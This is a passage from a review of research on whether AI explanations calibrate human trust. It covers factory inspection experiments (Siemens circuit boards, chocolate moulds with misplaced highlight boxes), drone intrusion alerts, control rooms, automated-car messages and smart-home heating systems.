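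They also cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In a study they cite of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That figure combines the effects of the biased advice and the explanations, so the drop can't be attributed to the explanations alone, but the explanations were not enough to make clinicians notice the bias.

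The theoretical argument by Afroogh and colleagues goes too far, because an explanation can be incomplete and still correct. A class activation map does not show how a network detected a missing pin, but in a suitable network it gives the exact contribution of each region to the score. Afroogh and colleagues limit their argument to explanations added to complex models afterwards, so it does not apply to a vibration sensor that compares one number with two thresholds.

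Some people would rather have experts test a system's outputs and certify it, much as doctors relied on trials of paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. This is sensible for edge devices because certification takes no computing power on the device. But a certificate covers only the conditions of the test, and it doesn't help an inspector with individual parts.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to trust calibration as a goal because it assumes that somebody knows the right answer and that the task and its aims are fixed. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly, but the shorter path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. The hiker's trust in the answer was justified, but it had little to do with whether the decision was good.

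Their objection matters less for narrow tasks. A plastic part either has all its pins or lacks one, so researchers can measure whether an inspector trusts the camera when it is right. The objection matters more for a car that must balance speed, comfort and the safety of other people, because passengers and pedestrians may disagree about which decision was right.

### Making people check

One reply to the critics is cognitive forcing, a design approach that makes people think before they accept an output. A common version hides the AI's answer until the person has given their own. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance even when explanations are available.

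Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few measures with positive results. Across all the measures tested, seven of the 22 experiments reported better reliance, five reported worse reliance and six found no clear effect. These counts do not show how large the effects were. Twenty of the experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not hold for an operator who has watched the same machine for years.

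A prompt also takes time, and nobody can judge every container on a line that rejects one every few seconds. A factory could instead hold back an occasional part and ask the operator to judge it before seeing the camera's verdict. If someone later established which parts were defective, the factory could also calculate its own switching and keeping rates.

But checking can also make people trust a system too little. Honeycutt and colleagues had people review the output of a simulated system that marked objects in pictures. Some participants corrected the position of the marks, while others only said whether the system was right. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, although its accuracy was the same. All groups also wrongly thought it was getting worse over time. In similar experiments on sorting texts by topic, where participants adjusted a list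 of relevant words, making corrections did not lower trust or perceived accuracy, and people wrongly thought the system was improving. Finding defects with a camera is more like the picture task, so operators who correct the camera's output all day may come to underrate it.

### Telling people about a model's limits

Ventura and colleagues tested whether a warning about a model's weaknesses improves calibration. In an online survey, they showed 418 people in the UK finished images with results from a model that looks for skin cancer. The model did not run on a device during the study. Each image came with a cancer score, a score for how familiar the case was to the model, and a heat map made with integrated gradients. Participants rated their trust in each of 15 predictions and estimated its accuracy, but did not make a diagnosis.

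Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, and three groups saw examples with high confidence, low confidence, or one of each. The group that saw one of each also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

The warning had little effect. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it changed how closely people's trust ratings matched the model's performance in only three of six analyses, and the shifts were small and inconsistent. It made no difference to scores on a 30-question trust survey after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand. Trust ratings also did not come to match performance more closely over the 15 cases. This is not very surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were correct, information a factory operator can get by opening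 the reject bin.

The choice of cases seemed to matter far more. The researchers had divided the cases into five sets, and the set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust was calibrated, while the warning and examples added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. However, much of the effect may come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70% and the model was right in 70% of one set and 50% of another, people who saw the first set would look perfectly calibrated and those who saw the second would be off by 20 points, even if nobody had noticed a difference in quality. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

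The study is therefore evidence against relying on a general warning in a manual, but not against telling people about a specific weakness. If the warning is "Blurred pictures can change the result", users have to work out which pictures are too blurred. A device that measures blur could give the warning only when a picture is too blurred.

### Explanations that people can verify

The most promising approach is to give people something they can check quickly, like the cited clues that helped quiz players drop wrong answers. This use of evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both whether an answer was right and whether players chose it. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, and the agents may have cited better evidence on easier questions.

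An inspector who finds a pin missing at the spot a heat map marks can confidently reject the part, even if the network was reacting to a shadow. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help with that one part, but the inspector needs a faithful one to judge whether the camera will still work tomorrow, when somebody may have moved the lamp.

This kind of checking also helps mainly when the camera rejects a sound part, because the inspector can look at the marked spot and find nothing wrong. When the camera passes a defective part, it marks nothing, so the inspector has to search the whole part.

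## Evidence from industrial operators

A few experiments have tested AI explanations in industrial work, either with factory staff or with tasks that imitate theirs. In all of them, a person made the decision with advice from a model, so the experiments are better evidence about how people check a model's advice than about how people supervise a machine that acts alone.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

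The strongest result in favour of heat maps comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested 48 workers there with an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. They judged the boards from stored pictures on a computer, not on a moving line.

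Beside each board, the screen showed a picture of a defect-free one, as is normal at the plant, and a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly defect-free). The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 indicated a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. They randomly assigned some workers to also see a heat map of where the board seemed to differ from a defect-free one.

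| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective boards caught and the share of sound boards approved, so defects count as much as sound boards even though they are rarer. By this measure, the median error rate was five times lower for workers who saw heat maps than for those who saw only the score. The average error rate, which gives more weight to the workers who did worst, was about three times lower. Workers who saw only the score would have done better by accepting every AI verdict, while 73.1% of those with heat maps beat the AI.

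Senoner and colleagues conclude that heat maps help people both to follow the AI when it is right and to overrule it when it is wrong. The evidence that heat maps help people overrule it is weak. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 pictures, missing two defects and wrongly flagging three boards that had none. They also imply that the 22 workers without heat maps accepted a wrong verdict 15 times out of 110, and the 26 workers with heat maps did so 4 times out of 130. The difference is statistically significant, but everyone saw the same five boards, and another five might have been harder to judge.

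Most of the gain came from workers overruling fewer correct AI verdicts. Workers without heat maps overruled an average of about 13 correct verdicts each, compared with about three for workers with heat maps. The average number of AI errors that each worker accepted fell only from 0.7 to 0.2. About 95% of the mistakes that the heat maps prevented were therefore cases of under-reliance. Without heat maps, the AI had correctly flagged at least 85% of the defective boards that workers approved.

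The scoring scale may have contributed to these mistakes. A score of 85 out of 100 looks good, so a worker could easily approve a board with that score despite the instructions. A plain label reading "defective" might have prevented some of the mistakes without any heat map. The experiment did not include such a label, so it cannot separate the benefit of seeing where the defect might be from the benefit of a clearer warning.

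The result was different in a parallel experiment, in which 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with heat maps followed 82.1% of the AI's correct verdicts, compared with 72.4% for those without, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7%.

### Chocolate with the mark in the wrong place

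In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested what happens when a heat map points to the wrong place, which the Siemens experiment did not. They made up the AI's verdicts and placed the highlights by hand, so no model ran, on a local device or elsewhere. The 60 participants, 30 in each of two experiments, came from a university pool in Dresden and were not professional inspectors.

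Each picture showed a mould holding 81 chocolate bars, at most one of which had a small fault. Participants first read whether the AI had classed the chocolate as faulty, then had five seconds to look at the mould and decide for themselves. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some of which, such as nuts and air bubbles, were easy to see. The second used only fractures, the hardest kind to see, and the same lighting for every bar.

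The AI's verdict was right for 80% of the pictures. For an eighth of those, however, the box marked a sound bar while the fault was somewhere else. These are the results of the second experiment:

| AI's output | Share of pictures | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes | Time without boxes | Time with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault found, box correct | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
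| Fault found, box misplaced | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Fault missed, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Sound chocolate, no box | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |
| False alarm, box on a sound bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |

Across all pictures, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The effect on errors was statistically significant only in the first two rows. The first experiment showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Correct boxes lowered errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and misplaced ones raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%.

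When the AI correctly judged a chocolate faulty but its explanation put the box in the wrong place, participants overruled it more than half the time. They relied too much on the explanation and so too little on the verdict. A local device could cause the same problem if its heat map came from a different copy of the model or was too coarse to mark the right component.

A correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 detected faults, and a misplaced box caused about 25. Assuming people kept reacting in the same way, boxes would increase errors on detected faults only if more than about 55% of the boxes were misplaced, so a factory could gain from even fairly poor highlights. Participants made fewer errors overall with boxes, but they were less able to catch the AI's failures. With boxes, more than 80% of all errors occurred on the fifth of pictures in which the AI had missed the fault or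 marked the wrong bar, compared with about 30% without boxes.

### Where the inspectors looked

An eye tracker recorded the participants' gaze 1,000 times a second, which let Müller and colleagues examine two possible causes of the extra errors. Participants might have looked at the fault without recognising it, or stopped searching before they reached it.

The recordings mostly support the second explanation. In the second experiment, participants searched the rest of the mould for an average of 1.6 seconds when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the fault in 53.6% of trials with a misplaced box and 74.9% of trials with no box. This drop of 21 percentage points is nearly as large as the 25-point rise in errors, so most of the extra errors probably happened because people never looked at the fault.

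The inspectors' total time hardly changed, because they spent much of the time they saved on examining the empty box. A manager who only timed them would not notice that they were searching less.

Participants seem to have looked inside the box, found no fault in the bar there and often concluded that the whole mould was sound. In false alarms, where there was no fault to find, the same habit saved time. Participants searched the rest of the mould for 2.1 seconds instead of 3.9 and made no more errors than before. They varied a great deal, though. Most searched at least some of the mould in most trials, and only a few stopped searching almost entirely.

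When the AI missed a fault and marked nothing, participants looked at the fault in 68.4% of trials with the box system and 68.9% without it. The error rate was 7.8 percentage points higher with the box system, but this difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not settle whether inspectors assume that an unmarked part is sound.

Highlights may also influence decisions that have no single right answer, such as whether a slightly damaged chocolate bar is good enough to keep. In a follow-up, *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll showed people pictures of faulty bars, half of them with a heat map. The maps had no overall effect on how much chocolate people discarded, but with a map, people discarded more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones. This happened only when people relied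 on the heat map alone. Always showing the plain picture beside the map would at least make it easy to check the original.

### Drone alerts explained by chat

Fluent explanations in words can discourage people from examining the data. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with alerts about cyberattacks on drones. A model made of decision trees analyzed network traffic and flight data, and 57 people reviewed its outputs after the event. These participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but not necessarily with operating drones.

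The model was 81% accurate on its test data. For the experiment, the researchers picked 20 alerts by hand, 14 with a correct verdict and six with a wrong one. They included wrong verdicts with high confidence and correct ones with low confidence, so that participants could not judge a verdict by the model's confidence alone.

One group saw only the verdicts. Another used a dashboard with Shapley values, counterfactuals, charts of how each measurement usually affects the result, and a tool for changing a measurement and running the model again. The last group got the same information by asking questions in a chat, where a language model with 70 billion parameters chose the right tool for each question and summarised the output. Even at four bits per parameter, that language model takes up about 35 gigabytes, so it would normally run on a computer on the ground rather than on the drone.

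| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct judgement against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Trust rating | | 4.20 | 4.23 |
| Usefulness and clarity rating | | 3.90 | 4.10 |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but people whose own judgement had been correct also switched to wrong advice far more often. Accepting every verdict would have given 70% accuracy, so the chat users gained almost nothing from their own judgement. The dashboard and chat groups reported practically the same trust, although the chat users kept a correct judgement less than half as often as the dashboard users.

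The gap between the dashboard group (29%) and the chat group (11%) is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences across all three groups at once, and with about 19 people in each, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Each person's keeping rate is also based on at most six alerts. The fall from 57% without explanations to 11% with the chat is much harder to attribute to chance.

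Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the dashboard may have encouraged people to look at the underlying data, while the chat turned the data into a coherent story that made uncertainty less noticeable. They propose making operators find the chart that supports the AI's claim before they can confirm a response, a form of cognitive forcing that they did not test.

### Control rooms

Operators of mines, paper mills and chemical plants have a different job from inspectors. They watch many connected measurements that change over time, and they need to decide both whether there is a problem and what to do about it.

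*Human-centered Explainable-AI* reports on-site tests of a prototype with control-room operators in copper mining and paper manufacturing. The prototype explained models that analyse measurements over time. Scores for the importance of each measurement were not enough for the operators, who needed explanations suited to the person and the situation. If a score shows that a tank's temperature contributed most to an alarm, the operator still has to work out what raised the temperature and which valve to adjust.

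*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project (15 partners, 2022 to 2025), likewise recommends explanations that fit operators' understanding of cause and effect. It also warns that operators often don't separate a model from its explanation the way developers do. An operator given a poor explanation may therefore lose trust in a good model, much as people in the chocolate experiments rejected correct verdicts because of misplaced boxes.

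According to the EXPLAIN Project, trust also depends on whether workers can control the AI and whether it stays useful in their daily tasks. Retraining a complex model on operators' corrections may take hours or days, so operators may see the same mistake again after correcting it. The guidebook advises companies to balance on-premises computing against the cloud because the explanations need so much processing.

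Operators' preferences are useful for design, but they do not show which explanations lead to better decisions. The people who reviewed drone alerts rated the chat as more useful than the dashboard, but they made no better decisions with it.

AI advice that improves decisions can also have a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that advised people in a simulated control room. The advice improved their performance and reduced their mental workload, but the researchers also found a trade-off with situation awareness, a person's understanding of what the plant is doing. This awareness may decline as people come to depend on the system. The decline matters most when the system fails, because operators then have to take over without a clear understanding of the plant's state.

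### Why the results differ

Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's correct verdicts at Siemens, in the X-ray and drone experiments, and in the harder chocolate experiment. Only the Siemens workers also rejected more of its wrong verdicts. Going by the published figures, boxes in the second chocolate experiment appear to have raised acceptance of correct verdicts from 76% to 91%. Rejection of wrong verdicts went from 74% to 71%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

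Being able to check the explanation probably accounts for much of this. A Siemens worker could compare the marked spot with the same spot on a faultless board and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient without the suspected lesion, and a faint shadow may remain ambiguous however long they look at it. In the drone experiment, the evidence was a set of measurements that few people can judge at a glance. The chocolate was easy to check inside the box but hard to check outside it, where the errors occurred.

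Inspectors on a real line can sometimes check a model's decision by picking up the part or testing it, but maintenance technicians often have no such easy check. If a model warns that a bearing inside a pump is wearing out, checking may mean stopping the pump and taking it apart. The technician could avoid that if the explanation pointed to a reading that can be confirmed from outside, such as an unusual vibration.

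Time pressure helps explain the chocolate results but not the X-ray results. Participants had five seconds to search 81 chocolate bars for a small fracture, and they ran out of time in about 4% of trials in the second experiment. The Siemens workers had about ten seconds per board and used half. The radiologists had 42 seconds per X-ray and used only about ten, so they had time to check more thoroughly.

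The consequences of each kind of mistake also affect how people use their time. Aharari, writing about defect detection in factories, notes that inspectors decide quickly in jobs where a missed defect has far worse consequences than a false alarm. The radiologists seem to have had a similar imbalance in mind, whereas a student looking at pictures of chocolate has no such reason to be cautious. The radiologists caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had heat maps, compared with the AI's 71.4%, and all of their improvement came from fewer false alarms.

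Heat maps seem to help novices about as much as experienced workers. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit board task with inexperienced people recruited online. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, and the share of defects they caught by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. The reference picture may have supplied most of the knowledge the task required.

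Experience can even reduce the benefit. In earlier research that Müller and colleagues review, computer-generated marks on breast X-rays helped less able readers but made the most able ones perform worse. Marks on luggage scans likewise helped inexperienced screeners most. Someone who already finds most faults gains little from correct marks but can still be misled by wrong ones.

The last difference is the AI's error rate, which was 2.5% for the circuit boards, 10% for the X-rays, 20% for the chocolate moulds and 30% for the drone alerts. When an AI is almost always right, anything that makes people follow it more will improve accuracy, even if they do not check its reasons. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on highly reliable marks and then make more mistakes when a mark is wrong. That effect did not appear at Siemens, but each worker used the system for no more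 than 35 minutes and saw only five wrong verdicts. A worker who sees correct verdicts for months may become less careful.

A normal shift would also contain fewer defects than the experiment, as Senoner and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiment, 14% of the boards were defective, and the AI was right about 26 of the 29 it flagged. If only one board in a hundred were defective, about two thirds of the flagged boards would be sound, as with the camera in the plastics factory. Workers would soon get used to glancing at the marked spot, finding nothing and approving the board, so they would miss a real defect if the AI marked the wrong spot.

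## Evidence from drivers and household users

The circuit board inspectors at Siemens were experienced and could compare each board they judged with a faultless one. People who buy a car or a heating controller get little training and may ignore what they get. For *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) installed in ten homes a heating system that learns preferences. They gave each household a 30-minute lesson and sent four one-minute videos, which several people did not watch.

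Consumers also have less attention to spare. A passenger may be watching a film when the car brakes, and a family may be asleep when the heating changes. Most consumers choose once whether to leave a feature on, rather than judging each decision as an inspector does. One of the heating users told McAreavey and colleagues that people decide whether to trust a system before they start using it. A one-time choice can only reflect how well the product works on average. That may be enough for a thermostat, since the owner can adjust it after a bad decision, but a driver who leaves lane keeping on still has to know when to take the wheel.

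### Messages about a manoeuvre

A car can tell people what it is doing ("braking") or why ("braking for a pedestrian"). *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) cites research in which giving reasons improved understanding and trust more than describing the action alone. According to a published summary of the systematic review *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, explaining before the car acts also improves trust and acceptance. Neither finding addresses whether explanations help people match their trust to the car's reliability.

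Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, cite a study in which explaining what detected objects meant for the car's behaviour produced the highest trust but also raised mental workload. They also cite evidence that drivers prefer explanations only in critical situations. They suggest that a car should track the driver's gaze and explain only what the driver has missed. They argue that a message about a pedestrian is redundant if the driver has already looked at that pedestrian.

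Hamid and colleagues tested a similar idea with 41 people, who sat in the passenger seat of a fully automated car in virtual reality. The passengers watched the road, did a counting task with regular pauses on a phone, or watched a video. One version of the car spoke as soon as anything happened. A selective version followed a fixed plan for when to speak at once, wait 20 seconds or stay silent. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the average ratings out of 7, first for the car that always spoke and then for the selective car.

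| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Interruption | Usefulness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 | 5.29, 4.63 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 | 5.05, 4.71 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 | 4.29, 4.98 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Spoke later | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 | 4.73, 5.00 |
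| Later arrival time | Counting task | Spoke later | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 | 4.44, 4.88 |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | Spoke at once | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 | 5.88, 5.56 |

Waiting 20 seconds made the messages less intrusive without making them significantly less useful. Silence made the car much less useful. In the last row, both cars played the same message at the same moment, yet their interruption ratings differed by half a point, which is a reason for caution about small differences. A message may stand out more in a quieter car.

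Average trust was practically the same, at 4.95 and 4.96, but silence tended to lower trust when passengers were watching the road and raise it when they were watching a video. None of the six differences in trust was statistically significant by itself, although the effect of the car's version varied significantly with the passenger's activity.

The gaze proposal would predict the opposite. Passengers who could see the pedestrian did not need to be told one was there, but some wanted to know that the car had detected the pedestrian too. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." A message about something passengers can already see can therefore still show them that the car detected it, but only if the system generates the message from what the planner used. In this experiment, the researchers had recorded every message in advance.

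When passengers watched the pedestrian cross, their pupils widened by 0.16 millimetres on average if the car was silent and narrowed by 0.06 if it spoke. Pupils widen with mental effort, so passengers may have been working out for themselves what the silent car was doing. But pupils also respond to brightness, and the scenes in the two versions were not identical.

People who already trusted automated cars liked the selective car better. Participants' initial trust correlated with the change in their trust ratings at 0.72, so a single setting for everyone would suit either the more trusting or the less trusting people, but not both. The participants were all between 19 and 30, and most had never ridden in an automated car.

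The experiment provides no evidence about calibration because the researchers scripted the car's behaviour instead of running a driving model, and the event ratings measured trust in the car's decision to speak or stay silent, not in its driving. A calibration study would need a car that sometimes drives badly and passengers or drivers who can step in.

### When the explanation is wrong

Explanations can lower people's trust in a car that drives well. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an earlier simulator experiment in which the car's driving and instructions were always correct. The kind of information the car gave and how it was presented affected how well people learned from it. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, then introduced errors into the explanations in a simulated driving study with 232 people.

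Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its ability. People even rated its driving lower, although the car drove identically in every condition. The drop was larger when the error was severe or the situation potentially harmful. Similarly, misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiment led people to reject correct verdicts.

The drop was unjustified in the simulation, but it might be sensible on the road. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, planned unsafe paths more often when its text and path conflicted. A driver who hears a wrong reason from such a car has grounds to watch it more closely. If a separate system writes the text, a mistake in it may reveal little about the driving. Passengers cannot tell which design a car uses unless the maker tells them.

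### Displays of confidence and uncertainty

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments in which showing drivers the automation's uncertainty had opposite effects on trust. Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple human-like symbol when the automation was uncertain, which raised both trust and awareness of the situation. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars, and their drivers trusted the automation less and took control sooner.

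Helldin's result is the more encouraging one for safety, even though trust ratings fell, because drivers should trust an uncertain car less and take over sooner. But lower average trust doesn't prove that trust was well calibrated, since people might become equally wary when the car is driving well. Researchers would have to compare the rates of correct and needless takeovers to find out. Hamid and colleagues do cite earlier work in which communicating uncertainty supported better-calibrated judgements of what a system can do.

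In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 people in virtual reality played pedestrians crossing in front of an automated car. The car used either an external display or its movement to communicate its confidence that it would yield. Participants preferred the display, and they saw the car more positively when it showed higher confidence. That response is appropriate if the displayed confidence is accurate, but an inaccurate display could lead someone to step in front of a car that will not stop.

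Carmakers who design for good ratings will therefore be tempted to make their cars appear confident. Colley and colleagues automated the process of designing for ratings. They recruited 74 people online, most of whom viewed overlays on a car's windscreen, such as coloured outlines of road users and the car's planned path. For some participants, software adjusted 16 settings, such as transparency and size, over up to 20 rounds. The participant rated the display after each round, and the software used the ratings to choose the next version.

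Continuing this process over three days improved every rating, including trust, perceived safety and mental load. The method quickly finds displays that people like. However, its goals don't reward displays for lowering trust when the car is driving poorly, so it might learn to hide warnings that people find unpleasant. A better goal would be to raise trust before good manoeuvres and lower it before bad ones, but the software would then need a record of which manoeuvres were good.

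Colley and colleagues cite two studies in real vehicles in which displays of detected objects and the planned path improved usefulness and user experience. The Concept-Wrapper Network also ran in a real car, but its preprint describes the reactions of only one safety driver. None of these results shows how often drivers took over correctly or needlessly.

### A thermostat with two numbers

Heating controllers are a good test of whether simple models solve the problem, because some are simple enough to write on a label. The system that McAreavey and colleagues built, called Squid, chooses a room's target temperature from the price of energy, which changed every half hour:

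target = preferred temperature + price sensitivity × price

The heating system starts with a preferred temperature of 22 degrees and a price sensitivity of −0.245, which means it lowers the target by 0.245 degrees for each penny per kilowatt-hour. The target is therefore 19.55 degrees at 10 pence and 17.1 degrees at 20 pence. Whenever someone changes the temperature by hand, the system adjusts both the preferred temperature and the sensitivity. In a winter trial, 18 people used it for seven weeks. The model ran in a web application that sent instructions to the radiator valve, not on the valve itself.

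Squid's explanations were a log of changes, a gauge of price sensitivity and a page of four charts. After the first few weeks, participants ranked six parts of the application from most used (6) to least used (1). Everyone gave the temperature controls a 6, while the page of charts came last with an average of 1.46. One man who liked AI for making life easier objected to having "four graphs for a radiator."

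Even two numbers confused people. The application showed them the temperature they would prefer if energy were free, and some asked how it could know. One user who always chose 19 degrees saw a figure in the twenties. The number came partly from the designers' starting value and partly from extending the model's line to a price of zero, which no household had faced. The figure matched the model exactly, but its label made it look like something the household had told the system. One couple also mistook the shaded band on the charts, which showed the model's uncertainty, for their comfort zone.

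Still, most participants understood the basic idea. In an earlier study of a similar thermostat, several people wrongly thought it learned what temperature they liked at each time of day. McAreavey and colleagues found no such misunderstanding. The explanations may have helped, but other parts of the design had changed too.

### People look when something goes wrong

In the second half of the study, the researchers simulated six attacks on each home by feeding the model false training data or altering the energy prices it used. The log of changes, which had ranked second to last, became one of the most used parts of the application, while the charts stayed at the bottom. Households reset a learned profile about six times each in this period, compared with less than once before.

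So explanations can change what people do, but the researchers had warned participants about attacks, shown them how to find one in the log and taught them to reset the profile. Only four of the six attacks called for a reset, so some resets may have been responses to false alarms, although one attack could also have prompted several. Participants found the altered prices much harder to detect than the false training data.

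People in ordinary smart homes show the same pattern without any staged attacks. *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (2018) followed 12 households for two years after they received smart home kits. The households studied a detailed dashboard at first, but later checked the system only when something was going wrong, usually on a phone or another simple display. A week-long test of explanations will therefore mostly measure new owners' curiosity. Owners who later want to know what happened can find out only if the device has kept a record.

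The owner may also look for the cause in the wrong device. *Connecting the dots* (2025) found that people often don't fully understand how the devices in their homes are connected, and that current interfaces hide those connections. If a motion sensor in the hall switches off the heating in the bedroom, an explanation from the bedroom valve alone may not help.

In *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018) wanted to use explanations to stop people from overriding the heating. In an early study, 14 people worked through scenarios with a paper interface, and suitable explanations could dissuade them from overriding it. Sixty others then saw simulated heating decisions with text, graphs, both or neither.

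Explanations, especially text, improved people's tested understanding of the system but did not change how much they trusted it. Trust rose with how well people felt they understood the system, with a correlation of 0.61. Felt understanding is a poor basis for calibrating trust, because a fluent explanation can make people think they understand a system when they don't. Discouraging overrides is useful only if the heating is right. A resident who is cold because a sensor sits next to an oven should override the heating, and a persuasive message about saving energy could delay that.

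### When the house acts by itself

People prefer different explanations depending on whether they can still do something about the decision. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people ranked explanations of automatic actions in six staged scenes. They preferred to hear the cause when under time pressure and a counterfactual when they wanted to change the result. The study did not measure trust or later behavior.

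In *The House That Saves Me?*, Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025) tested automatic responses to danger in a furnished laboratory home. The house could close its windows during a gas leak or open them in a heat wave. It followed written safety rules, and the researchers simulated the warnings, so no learned model was involved in the decisions. Of 48 participants, 37 did not want their home to act completely on its own, even in an emergency.

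More automation did not always make people feel less in control. During the gas leak, they felt more in control with the most automated version than with the intermediate one. During the heat wave, they felt less in control, probably because many disagreed with opening the windows. Some thought it would let hot air in, and one worried about burglars. Agreement with the action seems to matter more than the amount of automation. Explaining why the house opened the windows would not have removed the risk of burglary.

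In a follow-up with 16 people, the researchers asked how long a house should wait before acting, so that residents could stop it. The median answer was 7.5 seconds for closing windows in a suspected fire, two minutes for setting off sprinklers, because a false alarm would soak the house, and 24 hours for buying a new air filter. A countdown like this gives residents time to use an explanation. Household devices can often wait for one to finish, unlike a car that has to brake for a pedestrian.

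Some participants said that false alarms would reduce their trust, and they accepted errors with lights more readily than errors with sprinklers. One had lived in a dormitory where automatic shutters moved at six every morning to save energy, and found them irritating even though the reason was clear. These answers describe what people expect to feel. Henkel and colleagues did not measure whether trust changed with the system's accuracy over months of real alarms.

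### Alarms on the body

The same problem is more acute for wearables and home medical devices, which may give alerts every day for years. None of these driving and smart-home studies involved such a device, so their results apply only by analogy. But the number of alerts is enough to explain why users' experience with a device could outweigh any reason it gives.

Suppose a wristband detects falls on its own chip. Its owner falls twice a year, and the band catches both falls but also raises one false alarm a week. That makes 54 alarms a year, 52 of them false. If engineers halve the false alarms, 26 of 28 alarms are still false, so the owner may hardly notice the improvement. Keeping the band on is worthwhile if the benefit of getting help after one fall outweighs the nuisance of 26 false alarms, or 13 with the better version. An owner who judges the band by how often its alarms are right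 would switch off either version.

A message such as "hard impact, then no movement" adds little here, since a conscious wearer already knows whether they fell. Reasons could help more with conditions that people can't feel. If a glucose monitor reports that blood sugar is falling quickly, the wearer can check the alarm with a finger-prick test, just as someone can check the marked spot on a circuit board.

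People also learn more from experience about false alarms than about missed events. Someone who sleeps through a spell of low blood sugar may never learn that the monitor failed to report it. Automatic insulin pumps are even harder to judge because meals and exercise also affect blood sugar, so the wearer may not know what caused a bad night. Long use can therefore produce strong but poorly calibrated trust. A maker could partly correct this by comparing the device's readings with occasional independent tests and showing the owner both the false alarms and the missed events.

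Bad experiences can also affect more than whether someone uses a product. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people discussed fully automated cars. Some said they already handed over trust to others in daily life, so a driverless car felt less strange. But one said that one or two bad experiences could make them wonder whether to go out at all.

### Robots that announce what they will do

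*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a survey on household robot scenarios. Explanations that named only a specific action received an average usefulness score of 1.53, while those that described the circumstances and added a further action scored 4.06. The survey did not measure trust.

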